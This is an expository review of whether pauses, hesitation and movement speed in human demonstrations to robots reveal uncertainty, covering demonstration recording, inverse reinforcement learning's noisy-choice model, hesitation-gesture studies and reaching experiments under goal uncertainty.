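# Movement timing, hesitation and speed as evidence of human uncertainty

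## What a demonstration records and how robots learn from it

Learning from demonstration is a branch of robotics in which a robot learns a task from a person who performs it, instead of from a programmer who writes out the steps. It suits tasks that are easy to show but hard to specify. In *Recent Advances in Robot Learning from Demonstration*, Ravichandar, Polydoros and colleagues (2020) single out behaviour that people cannot easily script or express as an optimisation problem. A recorded performance is called a demonstration, and the person who gives it is the demonstrator. The recording shows where the robot's arm went and when it got there, including each time it slowed or stopped.

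Suppose a person guides a robot arm by hand as it carries a mug towards a cupboard with two shelves, both with room to spare. Halfway there, the arm stops for 1.5 seconds, then moves on, and the mug ends up on the upper shelf. The person may have been undecided between the shelves, unsure whether the upper one was clear, struggling with a stiff joint, or distracted by someone walking in. They may also not care much where the mug goes. The robot's interpretation of the pause affects what it does next time. It might ask which shelf to use if it treats the pause as indecision, or choose whichever shelf is easier to reach if it treats the pause as indifference.

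### Guiding the arm by hand or from a distance

The person with the mug is using kinaesthetic teaching, which means moving the robot's arm by hand to show it a task. The arm has to move easily, so its motors usually cancel its weight while the person pushes. *ALOHA Lightning* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built for fast two-armed tasks, in which the demonstrator slips a hand into two handles on each gripper, one for the thumb and one for the other fingers. The system stores images from three cameras and the position and velocity of every joint 50 times a second, so a 1.5-second stop produces 75 nearly identical samples in a row.

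In teleoperation, a person controls the robot from a distance through a device such as a joystick, a headset or a second arm whose movements the robot copies. The device affects what is recorded. *How Should We Teach Robots?* (Vanc, Behrens and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of teaching methods, explains that joystick users have to break one fluid movement into a series of shifts and rotations. The study also tested a hand-tracking control with a clutch, which makes the robot follow the user's hand only while the hand is closed. Users can open their hand to move it back to a comfortable position, and while they do, the recorded arm stays still even though the person is moving.

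The two methods also differ in what counts as an action. A joystick or a second arm sends commands that the recorder can store. A person who pushes the arm directly sends none, so Yao and colleagues use the joint positions the arm reached a moment later as the robot's targets. They also black out the demonstrator's hands and arms in the camera images, because the robot will later work with no human hands in view.

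Demonstration files from different laboratories contain similar data. *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the gripper's position and orientation, how far it is open, and a timestamp for each reading. Vanc and colleagues recorded the robot's pose, the state of the gripper and camera images. Neither dataset includes what the demonstrator thought or wanted, so researchers have to infer that from the movement.

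### Copying actions and inferring rewards

Imitation learning does not make this inference. The training program splits the recording into pairs, each matching what the cameras and joint sensors registered at one instant with what the arm did next. It then adjusts a policy, the rule that turns what the robot senses into actions, until the policy gives high probability to what the arm did in the recording. Yao and colleagues have the policy predict a sequence of upcoming joint positions at once, which limits the build-up of small errors. In most of the 75 samples from the stop, the arm's next action is to stay where it is, and the program learns from these samples in the same way as from the route to the shelf. Yao and colleagues and Moon and colleagues both observe that policies trained on slow operators are also slow, and the training procedure is the same whatever made the operator slow.

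Inverse reinforcement learning uses the same file to try to infer the demonstrator's purpose. It represents that purpose as a reward function, a rule that gives higher scores to movements that better serve the person's goals. The robot then plans movements that score well under that rule. *Learning Time-Invariant Reward Functions through Model-Based Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Davchev, Bechtle and colleagues, 2021) recommends this method when demonstrations are too few to copy reliably. If the person chose the upper shelf to keep mugs away from a toddler, a reward function that captures this reason would still apply to a different cupboard, unlike the copied joint positions.

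One demonstration fits many rewards. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) point out in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that even a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal. To narrow down the possible rewards, the researcher has to assume something about how people choose.

### The noisy-choice model

The usual assumption is that people tend to pick better options and sometimes slip, with costly slips rarer than cheap ones. In symbols:

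P(path | R) = exp(β R(path)) / Σ exp(β R(path′))

The left side is the probability that the demonstrator produces a particular path, given that R is the reward function behind their behaviour. R(path) is the single number that R assigns to that path. The exponential, exp, keeps every term positive and turns differences in reward into ratios of probability. The sum in the denominator runs over every path′ the person could have taken, so that the probabilities add up to one. Papers often omit this sum and write that P(path | R) is proportional to exp(β R(path)). The rationality parameter, β, measures how reliably the person's choices follow the reward. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows without limit, the probability that they choose the best option approaches one.

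Suppose there is one path to each shelf. Let R be 2 for the upper shelf and 1 for the lower, and let β be 1. The probability of choosing the upper shelf is e² / (e² + e¹), or about 0.73. It rises to 0.95 if β is 3 and falls to 0.5 if β is 0. Only the difference between the two rewards matters, so rewards of 102 and 101 would also give 0.73 when β is 1.

The robot uses the formula in reverse, to infer what the person values from what they chose. Suppose it starts with two equally likely hypotheses: the person values the upper shelf one unit more than the lower, or the lower one unit more than the upper. After one demonstration that ends on the upper shelf, the first hypothesis has probability 0.73. A second demonstration with the same ending raises it to 0.88.

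One weakness of this scheme is that β and the size of the reward gap enter only as a product. A person with a gap of 3 and β = 1 behaves exactly like a person with a gap of 1 and β = 3, so choices alone do not distinguish strong preferences from careful choosing. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) states formally that nobody can identify β without a calibration reward that is already known. Any argument that infers weak preferences from a demonstration has to solve this problem, and one hope is that timing might supply the missing information.

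The other weakness is in the denominator, which sums over the options the demonstrator could have chosen. The demonstrator is not given a list of these options. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat a demonstration as a choice from all the trajectories the person could have shown, and they warn that a wrong guess about that set can spoil the inference. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, ran an online study that illustrates the problem. People chose between a route to the left of an obstacle and an equally long one to the right, and 47.5% went left. Other participants saw the same picture with two more routes on the right, similar to the existing one. The noisy-choice model predicted that the share going left would fall to 23%, because the right now had three entries in the sum, but 41% went left.

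### Path and timing

A recorded trajectory consists of a path, which is the sequence of the arm's positions, and its timing, which is when the arm reaches each position. *Expressive Robot Motion Timing* (Zhou, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2018) represents these as separate lists of arm configurations and timestamps, and calculates speed by dividing the change in configuration by the change in time. This makes it possible to change the timestamps without changing the path.

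For the mug, let the path be 60 centimetres long and let the arm move at a steady 15 centimetres per second whenever it moves at all. (Real arms speed up and slow down, which changes nothing here.) Two runs along that path might look like this:

| Place on the path | Quick run | Halting run |
|---|---|---|
| Start, 0 cm | 0 s | 0 s |
| 15 cm | 1 s | 1 s |
| 30 cm, arriving | 2 s | 2 s |
| 30 cm, leaving | 2 s | 3.5 s |
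| 45 cm | 3 s | 4.5 s |
| Upper shelf, 60 cm | 4 s | 5.5 s |

If the reward depends only on the positions in the first column, such as which shelf the mug reaches and how close it passes to a vase, then R gives both runs the same number, because their first columns are identical. The numerators in the noisy-choice formula are then equal, and the denominator is the same sum in both cases, so P(quick run | R) = P(halting run | R). This is true of every reward of this kind and at every value of β. The pause therefore has no effect on the inference, and a robot that watches the halting run ends up with the same beliefs it would have formed from the quick one. Bobu and colleagues repair their model by treating trajectories with identical features as one option and splitting its probability equally among them, but the two runs still have equal probability.

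Ziebart and colleagues tracked 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh and described each route by how many miles it covered on each type of road and how many turns of each kind it included. Ten minutes stuck at a junction would not change that description. The researchers did use time when preparing the data, splitting the tracks into separate trips wherever a cab stood still for longer than a set threshold.

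A reward that "depends only on positions" can still be affected by a stop, because many reward functions add up a score at every time step. A stop then adds 75 more scores for the position where the arm is standing, so the total changes although the path has not. In *CHOMP*, a method for planning arm movements, Ratliff, Zucker and Bagnell address the same problem with obstacle penalties. If the penalty for being near an obstacle accumulates over time, the arm can reduce it by moving past faster. They instead add up the penalty per unit of distance travelled, so changes of speed don't affect it. The result about the two runs holds for rewards calculated this way, and for rewards that depend only on where the path leads.

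Summing over time makes the pause count, but as a sign that the person likes that spot rather than as a sign of uncertainty. In Ziebart and colleagues' method, training adjusts the reward until the model's expected number of visits to each kind of place matches the demonstrator's. In the mug demonstration, sampled 50 times a second, the pause would add 75 visits to a spot in mid-air, and training would raise the reward for whatever features that spot happens to have.

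Another common version of the noisy-choice model gives less weight to rewards that arrive later. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) states the model this way, multiplying each step's reward by one more factor of a discount γ than the step before. If γ is 0.99 per sample and all the reward comes from setting the mug down, a delay of 75 samples leaves the halting run with 47% of the quick run's score. The same delay lowers the score by more when the person values the outcome more, so under this formula a halting run is evidence that they value it less. The formula doesn't account for a person who values the outcome highly and pauses to think.

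Davchev and colleagues treat differences in speed as something to correct for. They note that earlier methods of inverse reinforcement learning needed demonstrations of consistent duration and speed. Their method stretches or compresses the learned reward by the ratio of a base duration to the duration of each demonstration, which for the mug would be 4 / 5.5, or about 0.73. This suits a demonstrator who is slower throughout better than one who stops once, because it spreads the extra time evenly over the whole run.

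### Measuring the timing

Anyone who wants to use the pause therefore has to describe it separately from the path. Five measures cover most of the research on the subject:

- Response time runs from the prompt to the start of movement. If someone says "put the mug away" and the arm first moves 0.8 seconds later, the response time is 0.8 seconds. A recording that begins with the movement itself contains no response time.
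- Movement time runs from the start of movement to its end. In the halting run it is 5.5 seconds, stop included.
- Pause length is how long the movement stays below a stated speed threshold, here 1.5 seconds.
- Peak speed is the highest speed that the arm reaches during the movement.
- Jerk is the rate of change of acceleration. A movement with many small corrections has a lot of it, which is why some scores for smoothness build on it.

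Jerk has to be interpreted carefully because software usually computes it by differencing the recorded positions three times, and each round magnifies the noise. At 50 samples a second, one position reading that is off by a tenth of a millimetre produces a false jerk of up to 37.5 metres per second cubed. The real jerk in a smooth four-second reach over 60 centimetres stays below 1 metre per second cubed.

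Pause length depends on the threshold, since a higher one also includes some of the slowing before a stop and the speeding up after it. It also depends on what counts as movement. Moon and colleagues measure progress along a path by combining the gripper's travel with its rotation and its opening. A quarter turn of the wrist counts the same as 47 centimetres of travel. If the person had spent the 1.5 seconds turning the mug's handle to face outwards, a record of position alone would show a pause, while theirs would show steady progress.

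Once the threshold and the kind of movement are fixed, two researchers who open the same file will agree on whether it contains a pause. Calling a pause, slowing or retreat "hesitation" means claiming that an unresolved decision caused it, which speed readings alone cannot establish. Writers on robotics often conflate pauses with hesitation. Vanc and colleagues use the length of a demonstration as a stand-in for effort, and they attribute long demonstrations to slower motion, additional corrections, hesitation or extra time spent on alignment. Only hesitation refers to the demonstrator's state of mind, and duration alone cannot distinguish it from the other causes.

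People watching a robot also take pauses as a sign of uncertainty. Zhou and colleagues showed 40 people a robot arm carrying a cup along one fixed path, and the viewers rated the arm as less confident when it paused on the way. The researchers had programmed the pause, so it did not reflect any doubt. In a trial with ten participants, however, *Unconscious and Intentional Human Motion Cues for Expressive Robot-Arm Motion Design* (2025) found that a longer stop before lifting an object made a robot arm seem more intelligent.

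## Hesitation gestures and pauses made for a watcher

Researchers call a halting or retreating arm movement a hesitation gesture if other people recognise it as hesitation. For example, when two people reach for the last clean plate, one may stop short, draw back a few centimetres and wait, and the other may then take the plate without either of them speaking. The definition depends on what onlookers recognise, and it leaves open what the person who moved was thinking.

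### From human reaches to a robot arm

Much of the research on these gestures comes from AJung Moon (not the Moon of the retiming study), who began it at the University of British Columbia. For *Did you see it hesitate?*, Moon, Parker and colleagues (2011) recorded people making reach-and-retract movements, some with hesitation gestures and some with ordinary arm movements. They replayed both kinds on a robot arm with six joints, then asked 86 survey respondents to watch the human and robot versions and score whether they saw hesitation. The respondents could recognise hesitation in the robot arm too, from its movement alone.

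These gestures differ from the halting run with the mug, which stopped and then continued along the same path. A hand that draws back passes some positions twice and may never arrive, so its path changes as well as its timing, and even a robot that ignored timing would detect the retreat.

In the thesis *What should a robot do?*, Moon (2012) used the recordings to design robot movement. The first of its three studies, a pilot experiment followed by six online surveys, confirmed that people see hesitation in robot movements that mimic human ones. Moon then extracted the Acceleration-based Hesitation Profile from the human movements, which specifies how the arm's acceleration should rise and fall.

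In a standard smooth reach, the hand speeds up, then brakes equally hard and stops at the target. A hesitation shaped to the profile starts the same way, but the hand then brakes early, and harder than it sped up. The braking fades gradually and ends in a very slight push forwards, leaving the hand almost at rest, well short of the target.

In one example, a robot hand starts 40 centimetres from an object and accelerates at up to 0.26 metres per second squared, reaching a top speed of about 15 centimetres per second. It then brakes at up to 0.32 metres per second squared, about a quarter harder than it accelerated. Roughly 0.8 seconds after top speed, and just under 6 centimetres further on, it has covered 12 of the 40 centimetres and is still moving forwards at less than 1 centimetre per second. An arm that stopped from the same top speed in a twentieth of a second would have to brake at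 about 3 metres per second squared, nearly ten times as hard.

What the arm does next also matters. Robots can respond to a blocked reach in at least three ways:

| Response | How the arm slows | What it does next |
|---|---|---|
| Abrupt avoidance | Stops at once | Holds still for a while, then returns |
| Hesitation with retreat | Brakes gradually, following the profile | Returns immediately |
| Hesitation with persistence | Brakes gradually, following the profile | Lingers with small jerky movements, and reaches again if the object comes free in time |

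In the table's 40-centimetre example, the retreating hand spends only about a quarter of a second below 1 centimetre per second before it turns back. A program that looked for pauses of half a second or more could miss this hesitation and instead flag the abrupt stop, which Moon used as the contrast.

### Working alongside a hesitating robot

In the second study of the thesis, Moon validated the profile with observers, and in the third, people shared a task with a robot. When the person and the robot came into conflict over a resource, the robot responded with either a hesitation gesture or the abrupt avoidance typical of industrial robots. People recognised the hesitation both when watching the robot and when working with it. Compared with abrupt avoidance, the hesitation gestures did not significantly improve or worsen people's perception of the robot or the team's performance.

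A null result like this doesn't prove that the two responses are equivalent, since an experiment can miss a small real difference. It is also not very surprising, because Moon designed the hesitation to do the same job as the abrupt stop, which was to avoid a collision. If the robot gives way in both cases, the person gets the object either way, so making the gesture more expressive can change little.

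Moon's later work, *Negotiating with robots* (2017), presents the Negotiative Hesitation Generator, a program that produces a robot's hesitation movements in real time in response to what a person does. When two people reach for the same thing, they often settle the conflict through a brief exchange in which one slows down, the other slows down too, and then one of them goes ahead. The generator lets a robot take part in such an exchange instead of making one fixed movement and withdrawing. In experiments on a task designed so that conflicts would often arise spontaneously, these negotiations could resolve conflicts faster and significantly improve the outcome of the task without putting the person at risk.

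In *Design of Hesitation Gestures for Nonverbal Human-Robot Negotiation of Conflicts*, Moon, Hashmi and colleagues (2021) extracted the features of the hesitations that people use when they negotiate, and used them to build the generator. They compared the robot behaviour it produced with a robot that simply stopped, and the generator did better. Some of the benefit may have come from the robot's rule for when to yield and when to try again, with the human-like look of the movement contributing less. Testing the look alone would require a robot that followed the same rule with unexpressive movements.

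### Doubt about who goes first

In all of this work, the hesitation arises from a conflict over something that two parties want to use. The person knows what they want and where it is, but not what the other party is about to do. Even perfectly cooperative agents run into such conflicts because each has imperfect knowledge of the other's behaviour, as Hart, Gleeson and colleagues (2014) observe in *Gesture, Gaze, Touch, and Hesitation*, an overview of research that includes Moon's.

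A small calculation shows how little this kind of hesitation reveals about values by itself. Let V be what it is worth to a person to take the plate now, K the cost of bumping hands, and p the probability, in the person's own estimate, that the other hand will keep coming. Count waiting as zero. The expected value of going ahead is then

(1 − p)V − pK

This equals zero when p = V / (V + K), and at that point the person has no reason to prefer either going or waiting. If K is 1, someone who barely wants the plate (V = 1) is torn when p is 0.5, while someone who wants it badly (V = 9) is torn when p is 0.9. Both may freeze with a hand in mid-air, and the two recordings could look identical.

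The pause carries some information about V, but only for an observer who already knows p and K. A robot with a good view of both hands might estimate p, but it would still need to know K, the person's private estimate of how bad a collision would be.

Most demonstrations lack the cause of hesitation that Moon studied, because no other hand is competing with the demonstrator's. A person who guides a robot arm towards a cupboard, for example, has the cupboard to themselves. That cause could return if a colleague were working at the same bench, or if the demonstrator thought the robot might move by itself. Otherwise, a robot designer who uses the Acceleration-based Hesitation Profile to detect doubt in demonstrations has to assume that people who are unsure which of two shelves to choose move like people who are unsure whether to yield, which Moon's experiments did not test.

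### Recognising a gesture and knowing its cause

The 86 respondents showed that hesitation gestures have a shared meaning, but people also saw hesitation in the robot arm, which had no decision to make. To find out whether the people who made the gestures were in doubt, researchers would need a separate measure, such as asking each person immediately after the movement.

In *Anatomy of Uncertainty*, Bector, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) design movements to show that a robot is unsure of what its sensors detect. They distinguish five states (confidence, curiosity, hesitance, fear and inactivity) and place each on two scales from −1 to 1, commitment and vigilance. Commitment is high when the robot's arm advances towards its goal, around zero when it stops, and negative when it retreats. Vigilance is high when much of the movement goes into looking and checking. Pure curiosity scores 1 on both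 scales, because the arm keeps advancing while it looks around. Pure hesitance is near zero on both, with the arm wavering between approach and withdrawal.

The researchers showed people videos of the robot. For every trajectory, viewers picked the intended state more often than any other, and significantly more often than chance. This is good evidence that the five movements communicate the intended states, but it doesn't show that a person who stops is in one of those states. The scheme does help interpret the pause over the cupboard. Bector and colleagues treat pauses for checking as a form of vigilance, which separates a person who stops to find out whether the shelf is clear from one who has all the facts and can't decide.

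Observers may also interpret hesitation as a sign of more than doubt. *Journal Paper Published*, a notice from the Hong Kong Polytechnic University, describes two experiments on speech. In the first, participants listened to conversations with a robot and later took a memory test. They were significantly more likely to interpret the robot's replies as rejections when they were hesitant than when they were fluent. A second group of 59 people heard the same conversations presented as exchanges between humans, and the bias was as large. The listeners were treating hesitation as a clue to what the speaker wanted, which is often sensible in conversation because people soften a refusal by delaying it. The same guess is less suitable for arm movements, since a robot that made it would interpret a person's pause while reaching for the upper shelf as a rejection of that shelf.

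### Signals and symptoms

When a speaker politely delays a refusal for the listener's benefit, the delay is a signal, meaning a behaviour that someone produces so that another person will notice it and draw a conclusion. A symptom is a change in behaviour that a mental state causes whether or not anybody is watching, as when indecision slows a person's hand in an empty room. A pause can be both if someone who is unsure exaggerates it so that a colleague will help.

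Whether a hesitation is a signal or a symptom affects what a robot should infer from it. A signal can be precise because the person is trying to be understood. But people can fake signals, and they may not produce one when they are alone or think of the robot as a recording device. Symptoms are harder to fake, but they tend to be weaker, and causes other than uncertainty can produce the same slowing.

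The board-game experiments in *Unconscious and Intentional Human Motion Cues for Expressive Robot-Arm Motion Design* allow a rough comparison. Participants played a simplified version of Geister, in which each player has blue pieces to protect and a red piece as bait, and the opponent can't tell them apart. The researchers tracked the wrists of four men over ten games and analysed 29 forward moves, 18 with blue pieces and 11 with red. Players paused for less time before letting go of a blue piece than a red one. They also tended to put blue pieces down more slowly and pull the hand away faster, although these differences were weaker.

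The researchers then asked eight men to show, as they moved a piece, that they wanted the opponent to take it if it was red and leave it if it was blue. The differences between red and blue became larger, and most participants held a red piece longer before lifting it. But most also pulled the hand away faster from the red piece, whereas players in the real game had tended to pull away faster from the blue. The clearest natural difference had been in the stop before letting go, but here the participants split, some making it longer for blue and some for red. A robot that had learned the natural cues would have misread many of the deliberate ones.

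The samples are too small to support strong conclusions. The study tested six phases of the movement, and only one of the natural differences passed the usual 5% threshold. With six independent tests and no real effects, the chance of at least one such result is about 26%. The natural moves also weren't purely involuntary signs of the player's state, because players faced an opponent and had good reason to hide which pieces mattered to them. A player who keeps a steady hand to bluff is also moving for a watcher. The researchers describe the natural pattern as a sign of hesitation or caution under risk, but they didn't measure either.

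Some engineers assume from the outset that stillness is a sign of hesitation. *A Vision Based Framework Integrating Attention and Action Cues* (2026), a paper on estimating the mental workload of people who assemble products with a robot, includes a score called operation hesitation demand. A camera tracks the worker's hand, and time counts as hesitation when the hand stays nearly still during a period of collaboration and the operation is unfinished. The score is the share of collaboration time spent hesitating, so 9 seconds of such stillness in a minute of collaboration gives a score of 0.15.

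The rationale for the hesitation score is that people may stop moving while they resolve uncertainty and interpret information about the task. But the score also counts time spent waiting for the robot's help, so a slow robot would raise a worker's score even if the worker knew exactly what to do. Holding still on purpose to let the robot go first would also raise the score, though this pause is a signal and arguably a sign of good coordination.

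### Pauses that mark the goal

Teachers pause to help their pupils, and those pauses can signal certainty rather than doubt. Theofilis, Lohan and colleagues (2013), in *Temporal emphasis for goal extraction in task demonstration to a humanoid robot*, asked people with no special training to show the humanoid robot iCub how to stack three boxes. A robot watching the demonstration has to work out which arrangement is the goal, because one box on the table, a stack of two and a stack of three each stay still for a moment.

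The researchers measured how long each arrangement of boxes stayed still. People left the boxes still for significantly longer after completing the whole stack than after the intermediate steps. A simple learning algorithm given only these durations identified the end goal. For example, if the first box stood for 0.8 seconds before the next arrived, the pair for 0.9 seconds, and the full stack for 2.5 seconds, even a program that only picked the longest interval would choose the full stack.

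Theofilis and colleagues describe the longer pause as working like emphasis. It could also be a by-product of finishing, and the durations don't rule this out. After the last box the person has nothing left to do, so the stack stands still until they start something else or the recording ends. A researcher could separate the two explanations by having people build the same stack with no robot present, or by asking them to go straight on to another task. Under either explanation, a long stillness at the end of a sequence gives the robot a useful clue to the goal. Theofilis and colleagues propose it as a complement to other ways of finding goals.

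This result also partly supports the kind of inverse reinforcement learning that counts visits to each place. That method wrongly treated the mug's stop as a preference for a spot in mid-air, but it gives the right answer with the boxes. The finished stack collects the most samples, so training raises the reward for having three boxes in a stack. Whether extra time at a place should raise its reward depends on why the person stopped there.

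Robots can also pause deliberately to communicate. *Deliberate Delays During Robot-to-Human Handovers* considers a kitchen robot that passes ingredients and utensils to a person in a wheelchair and may also need to convey information unrelated to the handover. A delay in releasing the object can draw the person's attention to the robot. In such a case, the delay doesn't reflect any uncertainty about the handover.

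### Hesitancy on request

If people can pause for effect, they can also act hesitant when they have no doubt. In *Dance2Hesitate*, Bangalore Raghu, Soukhovei and colleagues (2026) collected such performances from 14 dancers, ten of whom had at least ten years of training. They asked the dancers to reach towards a Jenga tower, a stack of loose wooden blocks that topples easily, with slight, significant or extreme hesitancy. The dancers used their own arms in front of depth cameras, and eleven of them also guided a robot arm by hand (kinaesthetic teaching) from one fixed starting position to the same fixed tower.

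The collection contains 84 arm movements and 66 robot demonstrations, spread across the three levels, along with 70 whole-body performances. For each robot demonstration, the researchers stored the robot's joint angles, speeds and torques, and the position and orientation of its hand. A laboratory would store much the same kinds of data for a demonstration of putting a mug away.

The dancers had nothing to decide, because they had one starting point and one target, and the researchers told them how hesitant to be. The researchers fixed the goal so that only the expression would vary. The label "extreme" therefore describes what the dancer was trying to show. A program that learned to sort these recordings perfectly would have learned to recognise three levels of acted hesitancy. Given an ordinary demonstration, it might classify a person as extremely hesitant who was only moving carefully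 near a fragile object, and miss a person who was undecided but moved smoothly.

Bangalore Raghu and colleagues chose dancers as demonstrators because trained movers can repeat a performance reliably and keep the three levels apart. This suits a reference collection but makes it less like the behaviour of untrained people. The dancers could watch one another's robot demonstrations for about ten minutes beforehand, which helped them get used to the robot but may have led them towards a common style. Any agreement among them is therefore weaker evidence of a universal way of hesitating.

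The researchers acknowledge that the meaning of these movements depends on context. A pause or slow approach may suggest caution, uncertainty or deference in one setting and look like a malfunction in another. They propose collecting the same reaches from actors and puppeteers to find out which features are common to hesitancy in general and which are specific to dance. Dancers, actors and puppeteers would all be performing, so a direct test would add recordings of people who face a real choice with the same arm and tower and report afterwards how unsure they were.

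## What a single pause can mean

A person who stops with a mug halfway to the cupboard may need help, time, or nothing. The easiest way to distinguish the possible causes of the pause is to ask what would end it.

### Four sources and two other causes

Suppose that the cupboard's two shelves rest on old brackets, and that the mug has to pass through a gap beside the kettle to reach either of them. The demonstrator might stop for any of these reasons:

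- Doubt about the goal: they don't know which shelf they should use. They may be in a friend's kitchen, where each shelf has its purpose. An instruction, such as "mugs go on top", would remove the pause.
- Doubt about the world: they know which shelf they want but not whether it will hold. Information about the brackets would remove the pause.
- Difficulty of execution: they know what they want and have the facts, but the movement is hard to plan or carry out because the gap is narrow. An easier movement would remove the pause, for instance after someone shifts the kettle.
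- Weak preference: they know both shelves well and either will do. A better option would remove the pause, for instance if someone cleared the front of the lower shelf and made it handier.

A pause can have two other causes besides these four. A person may pause to signal something to a watcher, as when a teacher pauses over a finished stack of boxes. This kind of pause ends when the watcher responds. Bangalore Raghu and colleagues note that people also hesitate in order to soften a commitment.

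The other is an interruption. *HARMONI* (2025), a study of teleoperation, showed a red square on the operator's screen for 1.5 seconds at random moments. It kept the distraction that short because longer ones in pilot tests significantly worsened performance and made collisions more likely. An operator who stopped until the square disappeared would produce a pause as long as the one in the mug demonstration, but for a reason unrelated to the task.

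### Using the remedies as tests

Each remedy can be used to test what caused the pause. The table shows how four changes should affect the pause if it has only one cause.

| Source of the pause | Someone says "use the upper shelf" | Someone confirms that both shelves will hold | Someone moves the kettle | Someone makes the lower shelf slightly handier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt about the goal | Ends | Stays | Stays | Mostly stays |
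| Doubt about the world | Stays | Ends | Stays | Stays |
| Difficulty of execution | Stays | Stays | Ends | Stays |
| Weak preference | Ends | Stays | Stays | Ends |

An instruction can resolve the pause in two of the rows, because a person who doesn't mind where the mug goes will also happily follow it. A real pause can also have more than one cause. For example, someone who distrusts the brackets may also take extra care in the gap.

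A single recording contains one run under one set of conditions, so it seldom includes any of these comparisons. Even a second run with one change may not show what caused the pause. A pause caused by an interruption would probably not recur, so the change would appear to have removed it. Practice from the first run could have the same effect. Alternating several runs with and without the change would deal with both problems, if the demonstrator is willing to do them.

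*Understanding Acoustic Patterns of Human Teachers Demonstrating Manipulation Tasks to Robots* (Saran, Desai and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment that comes close to the easier-movement test. The researchers analysed demonstrations by 18 people, who each opened a box to get at a block and cut up a toy banana. Each person did both tasks by guiding a robot's arm and with their own hand, in a balanced order. The demonstrations with the robot's arm lasted about 119 minutes in total, against 24 minutes by hand. The goals and objects were the same, so most of the extra time probably came from the difficulty of moving the arm. These totals don't separate the time people spent stationary from the time they spent moving slowly.

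Skipping the tests can lead to the wrong remedy. *A Vision Based Framework Integrating Attention and Action Cues*, which counts near-stillness during collaboration as hesitation, suggests that a robot might respond to a rising score with a slower or smoother handover. That could help a worker who finds the handover awkward, but one who is standing still because the robot is slow would have to wait even longer.

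Without these comparisons, an observer has to rely on signs in the demonstration itself, and general impressions are a poor guide. When Zhou and colleagues asked 61 viewers to describe a robot arm's movements in their own words, the answers included "careful", "deliberate", "hesitant" and "indecisive", and the researchers found it hard to separate "deliberate" from "hesitant". In their follow-up experiment, slower movement made the cup in the robot's hand seem heavier, but a pause made the robot seem less competent instead. If people judge human demonstrators the same way, they will tend to blame the person for a pause caused by a difficult movement.

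### Where the arm stops

Suppose the routes to the two shelves separate 40 centimetres into the 60-centimetre path. A stop at 30 centimetres suggests the demonstrator is still choosing, because the mug could still go to either shelf. A stop at 58 centimetres, just before the mug touches the shelf, usually comes after the choice, so doubt about the brackets or trouble lining up the mug is more likely.

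A stop before a fork can be misleading, because the person may have settled on a goal and be deciding how to reach it. Zhang, Kemp and Lipovetzky (2024), in *Human Goal Recognition as Bayesian Inference*, studied this with Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes to marked positions. Participants first solved puzzles themselves, and the researchers told them which goal to reach, so they had no doubt about it. On some maps, one goal had two good routes and the other had one. People took an average of 6.83 seconds to plan the key move when their goal had two routes, and 5.94 seconds when it had one.

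The same participants then watched another player's moves and judged which of two goals the player was pursuing. On these maps, the length of the player's pause hardly affected their judgement. They gave the one-route goal an average probability of 0.58 after a short pause and 0.56 after a long one. The pause mattered more on maps where one goal was easy and the other hard. There, they gave the easy goal a probability of 0.86 after a short pause and 0.75 after a long one, which makes sense because solvers had needed 2.84 seconds for easy goals and 7.75 for hard ones. A long pause before a fork may therefore mean that the player is firmly committed to a difficult goal.

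The opposite mistake is to assume that a person who keeps moving past the halfway point has already decided.

### Aiming between two targets

In *Motor planning flexibly optimizes performance under uncertainty about task goals*, Wong and Haith (2017) made people start reaching before they knew where to go. In the main experiment, 16 participants moved a cursor towards targets 20 centimetres away. On many trials two targets appeared, and the real one lit up only after the hand had travelled 4 centimetres. Participants could guess and head straight for one target, or aim between the two and correct course later.

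The researchers also required participants to move slowly in some blocks of trials, taking about 0.61 seconds, and quickly in others, taking about 0.33 seconds. Moving quickly left them roughly half as long to correct. The table compares how often each strategy succeeded at slower and faster initial speeds, and how often people aimed between the targets.

| Speed early in the reach | Success when aiming between | Success when aiming at one target | Share of reaches aimed between |
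|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20–0.30 metres per second | 74.5% | 48.3% | 75.6% |
| 0.40–0.50 metres per second | 34.9% | 44.7% | 15.7% |

Aiming at one of the two targets succeeds a little less than half the time at either speed, as expected from a guess. Aiming between them beats guessing only when people have time to turn, and they mostly aimed between the targets when they had that time.

An older explanation of these in-between reaches is that the brain prepares a movement to each target and accidentally blends the two. But blending should not depend on speed, and the same pattern appeared in a second experiment that gave ten people much less time to prepare. Nashed, Diamond and colleagues (2017) tested the blending account another way in *Grip force when reaching with target uncertainty provides evidence for motor optimization*. Their participants held an object that needed a firm grip on the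 way to a target on either side, but only a light grip on the way up the middle. A blend of two firm-grip plans should produce a firm grip even in the middle. The researchers concluded that people make one plan suited to their uncertainty. Haith, Huberdeau and Krakauer (2015), in *Hedging Your Bets*, had already shown that a model of optimal movement predicts in-between reaches if the person is still deciding on the goal.

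How to interpret such experiments depends partly on when the target is revealed. *Motor planning under uncertainty* criticises an earlier study in which the final target appeared so early that the uncertainty was over before the hand moved. Wong and Haith avoided this problem by revealing the target during the movement.

Slow movement can therefore be part of a sound plan. Of the four combinations in the table, moving slowly and aiming between the targets succeeded most often, so someone free to choose a speed would have had good reason to go slowly. The point about free choice is an inference, because Wong and Haith set the speeds and ended a trial if the hand slowed by more than 40% after the target lit up. They noticed that people tended to slow down at that point, probably to correct their aim.

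A demonstrator who doesn't know which shelf to use might do something similar, steering the mug slowly between the two while trying to remember what their friend said. The recording would then show no pause, even though the demonstrator was unsure of the goal. Steering between the shelves only helps if the demonstrator is likely to get an answer in time, and not everyone does it. Three participants in the main experiment never aimed between the targets, so a direct path doesn't prove certainty either.

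### Retreats and glances

If the hand draws back, the person has probably stopped acting on their last decision. They may have changed their mind about the shelf, or seen a bracket move. But people also draw back to try a difficult movement again from a better position. Saran and colleagues list deliberately retrying a step among demonstration errors, and their participants often got the robot's arm stuck in positions from which its joints could not easily move it onwards. Backing out of such a position looks like a change of mind, even though the goal has stayed the same.

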